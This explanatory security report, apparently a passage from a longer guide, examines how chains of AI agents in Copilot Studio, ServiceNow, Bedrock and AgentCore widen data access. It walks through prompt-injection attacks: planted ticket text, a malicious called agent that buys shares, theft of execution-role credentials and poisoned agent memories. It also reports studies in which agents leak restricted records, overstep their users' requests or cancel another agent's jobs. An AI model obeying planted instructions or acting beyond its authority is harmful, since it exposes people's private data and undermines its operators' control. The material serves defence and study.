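The result is an upper bound only if the map is complete. Gomez's demonstration shows how a tool list can mislead a reviewer. His three specialist agents all reached the company's data through one server with eight tools. The sales agent could use four, and the finance and inventory agents could use two each. Copilot Studio enforced those lists, so the finance agent could not call the inventory tools.

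But Gomez found no authentication in the server's code. He had also put the server online through a link that allowed anonymous access, so while it was up, anyone with the web address could use all eight tools. An accurate graph needs an arrow from anyone with that address to every tool. It also can't treat the calls as limited by end-user credentials. The calls ran under the user's connection, but the server never checked who the user was. Step 2 should use the permissions that the server and the final system enforce.

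### Two agents that each pass review

In the invented company, only the 12 payroll staff may use the payroll agent, which still runs on the payroll manager's credentials. One of them, a clerk, also maintains the HR help agent, and he connects the two so that employees can ask about their own pay. The payroll agent checks only which agent is calling, so it accepts every request from the HR help agent, no matter who typed it.

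The procedure gives this result for the warehouse supervisor:

1. She may start the HR help agent, so it goes on the list.
2. The HR help agent reads the staff directory, which adds only entries she could already see.
3. It may call the payroll agent, which accepts the call, so the payroll agent joins the list.
4. The payroll agent's tool uses the payroll manager's account, which adds 5,000 salary records. All but one of them belong to other people.

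Every other employee can follow the same path, so reach rises from 60,000 person-record pairs to 25,000,000. Opening the payroll agent to everyone would give the same total, although only 12 people are on its sharing list.

The clerk may have told the HR help agent to ask only about the employee's own pay, but that instruction doesn't limit what the manager's account can read.

Each agent looks sound when reviewed alone, because it gives the people on its sharing list nothing they couldn't already see. All 24,935,012 excess pairs come from the connection between the two agents.

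Comparing the results of Microsoft's searches for wide sharing and builder's credentials would also miss this, because neither agent would appear in both sets of results. A reviewer has to look for chains that start at a widely shared agent and end at an account with more access than that agent's users have.

Changing what the payroll agent checks, or which credentials it uses, gives different totals:

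| What the payroll agent checks | Credentials of its salary tool | Pairs that employees can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The calling agent only | Builder's | 25,000,000 |
| The calling agent only | End-user | 64,988 |
| The calling agent, and that the requester is one of the 12 | Builder's | 60,000 |

In the second row, the clerk gets what he wanted, because employees outside payroll can each look up their own salary and no one else's. This works only if the platform passes along their sign-in at the handoff. The third row is also safe, but those 4,988 employees can't ask even about their own pay.

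*EAIR* (2026), a study of risks between agents, tests almost the same arrangement, in which an employee assistant that can search only a public directory has to ask a specialist agent that can read full records.

Microsoft's guidance gives another example of the general danger, in which a main agent isn't allowed to delete records but a connected agent is. The main agent shouldn't call the connected agent if that might delete records without proper approval. Microsoft advises builders to treat such a call like any other powerful action, with whatever checks or user consent it needs. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the main agent in the place of the user who lacks the privilege.

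How the two agents connect determines whether a real product would behave like the invented one. Copilot Studio lets an A2A connection use no authentication, an API key (a password for a program), or OAuth 2.0 (a standard for granting programs access). If an API key is the only check, the second agent can't tell which employee is behind a request.

Some products also check the user's own access to the connected agent. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users have to install each connected agent before they can use it. In a newer version of Copilot Studio, users need the separate access to connected agents that Gomez describes. The clerk's connection would therefore fail for the 4,988 employees who aren't on the payroll agent's sharing list. The clerk might well then ask the manager to share the payroll agent with everyone, which would expose every salary directly unless she also changed the tool's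 credentials.

The company at least controls both agents, so it can fix the problem itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this arrangement "singular governance", as distinct from systems where several organisations run agents under shared rules and open environments with no central authority. Its framework still includes failures between agents under singular governance.

### A way out of the company

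Now suppose the clerk also lets the HR help agent call the email workflow, so that it can send employees copies of its answers. The workflow accepts any recipient. For the warehouse supervisor, the procedure now records both of these triples:

- (warehouse supervisor, salary record 2731, read)
- (warehouse supervisor, any email address, send)

A salary can leave the company by email, although neither triple shows this. The payroll agent's reply becomes part of the HR help agent's conversation, and the model can then copy it into the workflow's text field. In one request, a user could ask the agent for a list of salaries and have it send the list to a private address.

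Once the supervisor can read a salary on her screen, she can retype it into her own message without using the workflow. But the workflow sends from the company's address, so the email looks official, and the message may avoid any restrictions on her own mailbox. The workflow also lets the data leave without anyone reading it first. If the agent follows instructions an outsider has planted in material it reads, it could carry out both steps without the user asking for either.

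A reviewer can find such combinations by adding two labels to the graph. One marks agents and workflows that can bring in restricted data, and the other marks those that can send data outside the company. An agent with both labels deserves a closer look, whether the labels come from its own tools or from the agents and workflows it may call. In the example, the payroll agent has only the first label and the email workflow has only the second, but the HR help agent has both. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes several limits on a chain, including one on combinations across different domains.

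### Connected agents in Copilot Studio

Microsoft announced connected agents for Copilot Studio at its Build conference in 2025. According to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, a builder can connect a main agent to a second one if:

- both agents are in the same environment;
- the second agent's builder has published it;
- the second agent's settings allow other agents to connect;
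- the builder making the connection owns the second agent, or someone has shared it with them.

By default, agents let other agents connect to them. A builder can turn this off with the setting "Let other agents connect to and use this one", but that blocks every agent. Microsoft says in a support note that a list of permitted callers is available only for older "classic" bots. The payroll manager therefore couldn't use such a list to accept one harmless agent and refuse the rest.

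Microsoft's ownership rule restricts who can make a connection, but not who can use it afterwards. In the invented company, the clerk meets the condition because the payroll manager has shared her agent with him. After he connects her agent to the HR help agent, the rule doesn't limit how many people may use the HR help agent.

Microsoft's rule also doesn't specify what kind of sharing a builder needs, though security researchers at Zenity Labs mention people with editing rights. If permission to chat is enough, sharing an agent with the whole company would let any builder in the same environment connect to it.

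Environments provide some separation. Microsoft says an administrator can give builders personal environments instead of placing everyone in the default one. Connections between Copilot Studio agents don't cross environments, so if the payroll agent had its own environment, the clerk couldn't connect it to an HR help agent in another environment.

Microsoft also limits the length of these chains. An agent that has connected agents can't be a connected agent for another main agent. If the HR help agent calls the payroll agent as a connected agent, no third agent can connect to the HR help agent the same way. A longer chain could still pass through a workflow that calls an agent, or through an outside agent that makes its own calls.

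An agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot can have up to ten connected agents, according to a notice to administrators (Microsoft, 2025). Administrators can see these connections, and users can turn individual agents on or off in each conversation.

### Zenity Labs' demonstration

Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* shows how someone could misuse the feature. The researchers built a customer support agent that could send emails from its owner's mailbox, because replies to customers had to come from the support address. The owner published the agent and left connections on.

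The researchers then played an attacker who already had access to the environment, such as a departing employee who wants to cause trouble. The attacker built a second agent, connected it to the support agent and told it to send emails. The emails went out from the mailbox of the support agent's owner. This worked because the platform allowed the connection and the email tool ran on the owner's credentials, so the attacker didn't need a password or a software flaw.

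The support agent's owner would have had trouble noticing the call. It appeared on the calling agent's activity page but not on the support agent's. Copilot Studio also gave the owner no way to find out which agents had connected. Zenity sells a product that shows these connections, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out the gap, but its screenshots support the claim that the entries were missing.

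Zenity's post describes a proof of concept and reports no attack on a real company. *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) also describes proof-of-concept demonstrations, but near the end it calls the matter an "incident", which readers could easily take to mean that criminals had used the method.

Zenity explains that anyone on the internet could trigger the email tool if the *calling* agent were public and required no sign-in. If only employees can use the calling agent, only employees gain access through it. Underhill also repeats Zenity's broader advice to assume that any agent with connections turned on is open anonymously to "the entire internet".

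The warning still makes some sense as a cautious assumption, because the owner of the second agent doesn't control who can use the first. In the invented company, the clerk could put the HR help agent on a public website without changing the payroll agent. If the payroll agent checked only the calling agent, anyone online could ask for salaries.

Zenity recommends turning connections off before publishing an agent, unless the builder has a reason to allow them. It also advises builders not to run sensitive tools on the owner's credentials. End-user credentials would solve the problem for the salary tool. The support agent is harder to secure because its emails have to come from a shared address, so the company would have to restrict who can call the agent or what it can send.

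### What has changed since the demonstration

Microsoft still says in its instructions that any agent can connect to another in the same environment by default. Builders who don't want this have to turn it off themselves.

Companies can now see more of what happens between agents:

- Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* lists call volumes, success rates and current status for child agents (small agents inside a main agent) and connected agents.
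- A builder who saves a snapshot of a test conversation can find the handoffs and the replies in it, according to Microsoft.
- Copilot Studio agents automatically send activity data to Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents. Microsoft says the data reaches administrators within minutes.
- As of July 2026, every new Copilot Studio agent gets its own identity in the company's directory, which helps administrators apply access controls to individual agents. Microsoft's *New and improved* also describes a preview feature that exports activity data for a whole environment.

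According to Microsoft's guidance, identifiers in the activity data typically link the main agent's session to the connected agent's. An investigator could use them to trace an email sent by the support agent back to the agent that requested it.

The support agent's own activity page may still not show the call. A count of calls is also less useful than a record of who started them and what the second agent did. Microsoft's audit logs record user and resource identifiers when people interact with agents, but Microsoft says the logs exclude some channels.

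Logs may also miss changes to an agent's settings. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs found that some administrative actions in Copilot Studio didn't produce the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation. Someone could therefore have changed an agent's settings even if the log shows no change. The finding concerned settings, so it doesn't show that logs also miss calls between agents.

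A company can use two harmless agents to check how its own environment records calls between agents. An employee uses the first agent to call the second, and an administrator then looks for the call in both agents' activity pages, transcripts and exported data. If the second agent's records don't identify the employee, that agent's owner can't tell from them who is using it.

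## How can an outsider or low-privileged user exploit a chain?

In the examples so far, everyone who gained access through a chain could send a message to its first agent. With prompt injection, an attacker instead places text in material an agent reads, such as a ticket, an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent and may not even work for the company.

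The attack works because the builder's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document all reach the model as text. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that models can't reliably tell a developer's instructions from hostile input. A reviewer therefore has to know whose text each agent reads, as well as who may use the agent.

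Anyone with an email address can potentially exploit a chain that includes a support agent. Zenity found hundreds of set-ups in which incoming emails automatically open tickets in Jira, a tool for tracking work, SecurityWeek reports. An agent may then read the outsider's text in the ticket. These set-ups are exposed, but they have not necessarily been attacked. Zenity also demonstrated an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, using text planted in customer support cases. When Einstein processed those cases, the attacker could change the email address on every case and route customers' messages through a server the attacker controlled.

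An outsider needs even less help from an employee when an agent starts automatically. If one of Copilot Studio's older event triggers starts an agent whenever an email arrives, the agent processes a stranger's text with the builder's permissions.

### The ServiceNow study

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published tests of Now Assist, the AI product of ServiceNow. In Copilot Studio, a builder chooses which agents to connect. Now Assist agents can find each other during a run, under three conditions:

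- The language model behind them supports agent discovery. Both models that customers could choose for conversations at the time did.
- The agents belong to the same team. Now Assist groups them automatically when a company deploys them to the same chat assistant.
- The agents are discoverable, which is the default when a builder publishes them.

A company can meet all three conditions without deciding to connect its agents. If it deploys ten agents to one assistant, each can draw on the other nine, which makes 90 possible handoffs. An eleventh agent adds 20 more. To manage the handoffs, one background component assigns tasks and another, the "Orchestrator", searches the team for the most suitable agent. AppOmni says most users and even administrators don't know these components exist.

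Aaron Costello, who ran the tests, deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One of ServiceNow's ready-made agents read and categorised incident tickets. Another could read, create and update many kinds of records. Costello also set up a low-privileged user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

The attack then went as follows:

1. The low-privileged user created a ticket with instructions in its description field. They directed any agent reading the ticket to copy text from a restricted ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.
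2. The administrator started a run in which the categorising agent read the new ticket.
3. The categorising agent followed the planted instructions and brought in the more powerful agent.
4. The agents copied the restricted text into the low-privileged user's ticket.
5. The user opened their own ticket and read it.

The low-privileged user never sent a message to an agent. ServiceNow's access rules stopped that user from opening the restricted ticket directly, both before and after the attack. The attack entered through the user's own ticket, which was also where information from the restricted ticket came out.

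In other tests, Costello used more complex text to make agents assign roles, including administrator, to a malicious user. This does more lasting damage than copying one ticket because the user keeps the new permissions after the run ends. Where the ServiceNow system could send email, he also had agents email record contents to an outside address.

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection stayed on throughout Costello's tests. He gives no success rate, so the tests show that the protection can fail but not how often. A person who can create tickets freely can keep trying different wording.

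### Why end-user credentials did not help

By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who started the interaction. Here that person was an administrator, who had permission to read the restricted ticket and update the new one. The access checks worked correctly, but they applied to the administrator's permissions rather than those of the person who had written the instructions.

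Narrow sharing didn't help either. Because only an administrator could use these agents, every run had an administrator's permissions.

The same thing could happen in the invented company. Suppose the HR help agent can call both the payroll agent and the email workflow, and employees can now add a short note to their own entries in the staff directory. The warehouse supervisor writes a note telling any agent that reads it to look up salaries and email them to her private address. The number of salary records at risk depends on who happens to ask the HR help agent about her:

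| How the payroll agent is set up | Run started by an ordinary employee | Run started by a payroll clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the calling agent; builder's credentials | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Checks only the calling agent; end-user credentials | 1 | 5,000 |
| Also checks that the requester is one of the 12 payroll staff; builder's credentials | 0 | 5,000 |

The second and third set-ups stopped the supervisor from reading her colleagues' salaries when she made the request herself. Neither stops her if a payroll clerk starts the run, because the clerk is allowed to read every record and is on the payroll agent's sharing list.

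Let R(p, x) be everything person p can reach by starting agent x, including through whatever x calls. A writer w who plants text could gain at most the union of R(p, x) over every agent x that reads w's text and every person p who is allowed to start x. For agents that start automatically, p is the account the agent runs under.

As before, this is an upper bound. To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to receive it, such as a ticket they can open or an email address they control. They don't need this if they only want the agent to do something, such as delete a record or grant a role.

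One highly privileged user is enough to make this union large, as the payroll clerk does in the table. In Costello's test, using a separate account that could only read tickets and set their category would have been safer than using the administrator's permissions, as long as the categorising agent couldn't call anything more powerful.

### ServiceNow's reply and AppOmni's remedies

ServiceNow told AppOmni that these behaviours were intentional and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that the product was working as configured. He told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". Because there is no bug to patch, customers have to find and change the settings themselves.

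AppOmni's first remedy is to run powerful tools in "supervised" mode, so that a user reviews each action before it happens. Costello says these attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision. Companies should also check a system-wide override, which is off by default. If it is on, any agent with one unsupervised tool runs all its tools unsupervised, whatever their individual settings.

Supervision depends on the reviewer spotting the problem. A request to give somebody the administrator role should stand out during ticket sorting, but a request to update the ticket the agent is already handling could look routine unless the reviewer notices that the new text came from somewhere else.

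AppOmni also recommends putting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for a particular task. In the test, this would have kept the categorising agent from finding the one that could update records. An attacker could still use planted text to misuse the tools within a team, so separate teams reduce the damage but don't prevent the injection.

The last remedy is monitoring, which includes comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. AppOmni sells a monitoring product, AgentGuard, and promotes it throughout the write-up. The company's advice on supervision and teams is easier to trust because customers can follow it without buying anything.

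### An ordinary user who reaches the second agent

A low-privileged user who can chat with the first agent can try to control the others directly. Unit 42 tested this on an energy management application that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides for training workshops. The application runs on Amazon Bedrock Agents and has a supervisor agent and three specialists, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand.

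The researchers acted as a legitimate user with access only to the chat window. They first worked out how the application routed requests, because a simple request could go straight to a specialist while a complex one went through the supervisor. They then asked what the specialists could do. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal its agents. It withheld their names but described their work in enough detail for the researchers to choose a target.

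Next, they worded requests so that the supervisor or router passed their text to the chosen specialist unchanged. This gave them descriptions of one specialist's instructions and another's tools. They also made the solar panel agent create a false support ticket requesting a refund of 20,000 and 1,000 free credits for the customer. The agent should have created tickets only for solar panel problems it couldn't resolve itself.

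The supervisor agent therefore did little to protect the specialists, because although its job was to divide up the work, it could also pass them an attacker's message.

Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself. Its researchers had left Bedrock's optional protections off. When they turned on the built-in filter for prompt attacks, it stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated. ServiceNow's protection did not stop Costello's attacks. The two tests used different products and planted text, so they don't give a general success rate for such filters. A company should turn the filter on and still ask what an attacker could reach if the filter misses an attack.

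### A called agent that misleads its caller

Planted text can also travel back up a chain. An agent that receives a task can put instructions in its reply, and the agent that called it may follow them.

Unit 42 demonstrated this in October 2025 and named the technique "agent session smuggling". A financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio called a research assistant through the A2A standard. The researchers controlled the research assistant and had made it malicious.

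In the first test, the user asked for a briefing on AI market news. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of questions that looked like requests for clarification. In its replies, the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its activity log had 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but a normal chat window would probably have shown the user only the answer.

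In the second test, the research assistant supplied the news and also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The research assistant had no access to the user's account, so it acted through the financial assistant, which did. This test assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, but the first test showed one way to find out.

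Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A and had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The weakness was that the financial assistant trusted the agent it called, so vendors had no single fault to fix. The researchers consider the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

They recommend asking the user to confirm important actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a push notification. They also suggest comparing each incoming message with the original request and ending the session if the message strays too far. Buying shares would be an obvious departure from a request for news.

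Agents can also present signed agent cards, which prove who they are. This helps against impostors, but a genuine agent can still send harmful text if an attacker has compromised it. For example, if the HR help agent calls a pension provider's agent, a signed card would confirm who sent the reply, but the reply could still contain an instruction to look up salaries.

### Default permissions in Amazon's AgentCore

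An agent may also call others that nobody listed in its settings. In AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, each agent has a form of identity called an "execution role". If that role lets the agent call every other agent in the company's AWS account, the graph needs an arrow from that agent to each of them.

Unit 42 reported in April 2026 that AWS's starter toolkit automatically created roles that gave an agent access to other agents in the same account. An attacker who took over one agent could use its role to call any other agent in the account, including more privileged ones. The attacker could also download other agents' software packages and read their memories, which store past conversations.

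The attacker needed a memory's identifier to open it. The researchers found one in a file inside another agent's package, so permission to download packages also helped them use the permission to read memories.

Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". So customers had to create narrower roles themselves.

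Unit 42 started from an agent that an attacker had already taken over. On 8 October 2026, Zenity published a way to take over an agent with a chat message, an attack it called AgentCorruption. In *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests. They asked it in a chat to fetch the temporary credentials for its own execution role and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack also worked through a tool for running system commands.

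The researchers could then use those credentials on their own computer. They no longer needed the first agent, according to Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*. Any instructions from its builder or filters on its chat no longer restricted them.

The default role covered AgentCore resources throughout the same account and region. The researchers could use it to call internal agents, read users' private conversations and retrieve passwords and access keys for connected services. If a company made one harmless agent public and kept the rest internal, anyone who could chat with the public agent could potentially reach them all.

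They could also alter other agents' long-term memories. In one test, they planted instructions that made an agent fetch further orders, before each answer, from an address they controlled. Planted memories can outlast stolen credentials, which expire within hours, so an employee could start a new conversation the next day and unknowingly trigger the attacker's instructions. A reviewer listing the people whose text an agent reads therefore has to include everyone who can write to its memory.

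AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. It says access to a role's credentials from inside the agent's virtual machine is expected and documented, and it advises customers to give an agent no more privileges than the people who use it. Under that advice, a public agent would have very few privileges. But the broad permissions came from AWS's own default role, so customers who accepted it got them without choosing them. It is fairest to call this an unsafe vendor default that customers could replace.

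AWS has since made this harder to exploit. New agents deployed since 14 February 2026 use a more secure version of the credential service. Zenity reported the default role's permissions on 12 January and found them unchanged on 22 June, but by 29 September AWS had removed the permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets. A company with older agents should check which version of the credential service those agents use and what their roles still allow.

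AWS did accept responsibility for a different fault in AgentCore. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a problem in the AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs a model and its tools. A signed-in user could put a tool call directly into a message, and the service could execute it without going through the model. This bypassed the security controls around the model, so the user didn't need prompt injection. AWS fixed the fault for all customers by 31 July 2026. Before the fix, a user could run only the tools that the customer had configured for that harness, so a short tool list limited the damage.

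## Do chains leak restricted data when nobody is attacking?

Chains of agents can leak restricted data in reply to an ordinary question, with no attacker and no planted text. The most direct evidence comes from *EAIR*, a study by researchers at LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame. In its delegation experiment, restricted information reached someone who was not allowed to see it in 70 of 90 runs.

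### An ordinary planning question

The experiment uses two agents. An employee assistant can search only a public directory, so it has to pass the employee's question to a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist can open the full record of a colleague, project or incident. It replies in free text, which the assistant uses to answer the employee.

The employee sends one message about planning and never asks for anything private. In one finance run, an employee called Alex asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Alex was entitled to six facts about the project, including its owner, its cost centre and its public budget status. The specialist opened the whole record and returned four more that Alex was not entitled to: the acquisition status, the forecast variance, the executive reserve and a sealed vendor bid of $2,437,910. The assistant passed all four on to Alex.

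The researchers wrote nine versions of the task, with three wordings in each of the three domains. They ran ten models nine times each, under settings that made a leak likely:

- The handoff didn't say who was asking or what that person could see.
- The specialist's instructions told it to trust the assistant as an internal colleague.
- The specialist's tool returned every field in the record.
- The specialist's goal was a complete answer, with no need-to-know limit.
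- The restricted facts were relevant to the question.

The specialist also had a tool for sending a question back before it answered. The researchers left this tool on to see whether models would check the requester's permissions unprompted.

Restricted information reached the employee in 77.8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.2% to 85.1%. Every model leaked at least once:

| Model | Runs that leaked, out of 9 |
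|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 |

Nine runs are too few to rank the models precisely. GPT-5.6 Terra leaked in six, for example, which is compatible with a true leak rate anywhere from about 35% to 88%.

Llama's low score may be due more to limited ability than to careful handling of restricted data. In one of its HR runs, the specialist replied with a broken fragment of data. The assistant then told the employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team, although HR had confirmed nothing. That run counts as safe because no restricted field leaked.

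### Pay stayed private, but performance ratings did not

In the 30 HR runs, the colleague's pay never reached the employee, but the performance rating did in 21, as did the field showing whether the colleague was on a performance plan or a watch list. Each restricted finance field leaked in 18 to 20 of 30 runs, and the status of a security incident leaked in 27 of 30.

The models therefore treated pay as private without any warning in their prompts, but were less careful with ratings, perhaps because ratings seemed more useful for planning. A tester who looked only for leaked salaries would have passed all 30 HR runs.

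The number of leaks found also depends on how a tester looks for them. The researchers put unique marker strings in the restricted fields, and searching for those exact strings found leaks in only 32 of the 90 runs. The figure of 70 comes from a language model acting as judge, which had to quote the passage behind each finding. Most of the gap came from paraphrase. For example, one assistant reported an "18% unfavorable variance" without repeating the marked text.

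A third method supports the judge's results. The researchers listed telltale phrases for each restricted field, such as "sealed bid", and searched the answers for them. The search found 64 of the judge's 70 leaks and flagged none of the other 20 runs. A company would find it harder to write such a list for its own data, because the researchers knew exactly which facts to look for. A filter that looks only for exact values would have missed more than half of these leaks.

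### The specialist rarely checked, and the assistant rarely stopped a leak

The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70. The other three runs all involved the same model in the same domain. The assistant never leaked restricted information when the specialist's reply was safe, so whether a run leaked depended almost entirely on that reply.

Specialists used the tool for sending questions back in only six runs, asking eight questions in total. They asked about business matters, such as which financial year applied, and only after opening the full record. No specialist asked who the requester was or what that person was allowed to see.

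This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds. The tool was described only as sending a question to the delegating agent, so a model had little reason to expect an answer about permissions. It is more worrying that no specialist used the tool's reply to withhold anything, even though the reply included the requester's identity and permitted fields regardless of the question.

### The repair

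*EAIR* then changed the handoff to carry the requester's permissions. Each handoff had to state the requester, the relevant record, the fields the requester could see, and the question. The requester's identity came from the signed-in session, and the list of fields came from the company's policy. Ordinary software rejected any handoff that lacked these details, and the specialist was instructed to return only the listed fields.

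In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee, and the assistant still responded to the task in all 20. The 95% interval for the leak rate is 0% to 16.1%.

An answer passed as a task response if it contained at least one keyword from the task, which is a low bar. In one of the new finance runs, the assistant left the required details out of all three of its handoffs, so the software rejected them and the specialist never answered. The assistant still gave a sensible answer using the public directory. It reported that the budget allocation was pending, named the project's owner and advised Alex to confirm the funding before committing to anything.

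All 20 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't one of the ten models in the original experiment, so there is no earlier leak rate to compare with. If it had previously leaked at the average rate of 77.8%, 20 runs without a leak would be almost impossible by chance. If it had leaked as rarely as Llama, in one run out of nine, that would happen by chance about 9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged whether its own answers leaked.

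The repaired specialist could still open the whole record, so the result depended partly on the model following its instructions. But the repair added the information missing from the original handoff, and the clean runs are good evidence that this helps.

### Why 77.8% is not a rate for real companies

The researchers deliberately chose the vulnerable settings and kept them fixed throughout the main experiment. The 77.8% therefore applies to a chain with all of those weaknesses at once, and the experiment can't show which mattered most. If the specialist's tool had run on end-user credentials and the final system had checked each field, the specialist would never have received the restricted facts.

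The choice of models also limits the result. None of the ten came from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI has since released newer models than its two in the table.

An experiment on agents' actions suggests that newer models can behave very differently. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, placed two agents in a simulated software release system. Each agent was responsible for one release, but its permissions also let it cancel the other's jobs. Nobody told the agents to interfere with each other, and there was no prompt injection.

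Three models never interfered with the other agent's jobs when the list of possible actions left those jobs out, even though they still had the tool to do so. Kanchi then added actions on those jobs to the list, rewarded the agents for beating each other and spelled out what they would gain. With these changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 52 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 interfered in 0 of 100 runs when Kanchi tested them on the same temptation, compared with nine out of ten runs for earlier models.

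This is encouraging, but it may not apply to leaks. The newer models mostly declined because interfering would harm the other agent, and rarely because the job was outside their assignment. Telling an employee about a colleague's rating can look like a helpful answer, so a model that avoids obvious harm might still do it.

*EAIR* also reports a leak in a system its researchers hadn't designed. An AI auditor read 100 recorded runs from seven other multi-agent systems. In one run, an agent needed an access token for a single service and asked another agent with wider access to its user's accounts. The second agent looked up every account password instead, which put the passwords for nine services into the shared record of the run. A later step got the right token but left the passwords there.

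### Leaks that never reach the final answer

Most other measurements count restricted data that passes between agents, even if no person sees it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with no restricted data in it, but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

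They then tested five models on 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In the runs without an attack, private data appeared in 26.6% of final answers, 69.3% of sets of messages between agents and 46.4% of shared memories. In 41.7% of all runs, including those with attacks, the final answer was clean but data leaked somewhere inside the system, so a review of the answers alone would have missed the leak.

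Final answers leaked private data less often with two agents (27.2%) than with one (43.2%). Splitting a task between agents can therefore make the final answer safer while spreading private data more widely within the system.

El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a leak whenever an agent shared a private field that the task didn't need, even if the receiving agent was allowed to see it. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, of which the task needed only three. These figures therefore don't measure broken permissions. The models tested are also old by now, and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

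The exact rate is also doubtful because the paper's results are inconsistent. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked data between agents. The paper attributes the difference to the attacks in its main test, but 69.3% of the attack-free runs in that test also leaked.

The experiment in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) matches the permission problem more closely. It used 485 scenarios in which one agent could legitimately receive a private value, and varied how many other agents took part and how they were connected. Nobody attacked the system. The overall disclosure rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. The share of runs in which the private value reached agents added by the new arrangement rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%.

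The 0% was guaranteed because the smallest arrangement had only the original two agents, with nobody else to receive anything. The 52.2% is still evidence that agents readily pass private data to newcomers who have no right to it. The software used to connect the agents made a far bigger difference, with leak rates varying about 150-fold between frameworks. A company therefore can't infer its own leak rate from someone else's test, even if its agents are arranged the same way.

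Both teams also tried filters on what agents send each other:

- El Yagoubi and colleagues built one that removed private fields the task didn't need. Leaks inside the system fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A filter on the final answer alone, in a separate test, did nothing to reduce leaks between agents.
- Ogundoyin and Ikram built one that checks who is about to receive the data. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% and kept 94.1% of the legitimate sharing. Removing everything sensitive was about as good at stopping leaks but kept only 20.5% of the legitimate sharing.

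In the second test, 95.5% of the remaining leaks happened because the filter did not recognise the private data. Exact searches similarly missed private data in the HR and finance runs, where agents often reworded what they disclosed.

### Single agents overstep too

Agents also disclose private information when they work alone, so some of these leaks have little to do with chains. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models as single agents on everyday office communication and measured privacy violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. A chain gives a leak-prone agent access to records that its user couldn't open.

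*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents stay within what their user asked for. An agent might, for example, delete emails when its user wanted only suggestions about which to delete. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tests, ordinary pressures caused this more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%). Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

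Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not be the cause, since more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. Still, the difference suggests that the specialists in the *EAIR* experiment might have overstepped less if they had asked about permissions.

### Limits that no single agent breaks

Agents can also break a company rule together even when each one stays within its own permissions. In another *EAIR* experiment, service agents could each approve up to $20 in compensation, and their combined payments exceeded a shared limit of $40 per customer in 47 of 60 runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey and Jain, 2026) found a related weakness in AI models that check agents' actions. Nine models almost always approved actions that looked harmless within a single run, but flagged the problem when they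 saw two related runs together.

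## How can each handoff be kept within the requester's permissions?

A chain of agents stays within the requester's permissions if each agent passes on no more authority than it received, which security engineers call *attenuation*. To enforce this, a company has to include the requester's identity in every handoff and have ordinary software, not the model, decide what the next agent may do.

### Four rules for a called agent

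When the HR help agent calls the payroll agent, the salary lookup could run with the permissions of the requester, the payroll agent or the payroll agent's builder. These options match the three kinds of credentials a tool can use. A fourth option is to limit the lookup to permissions that the requester and both agents all have.

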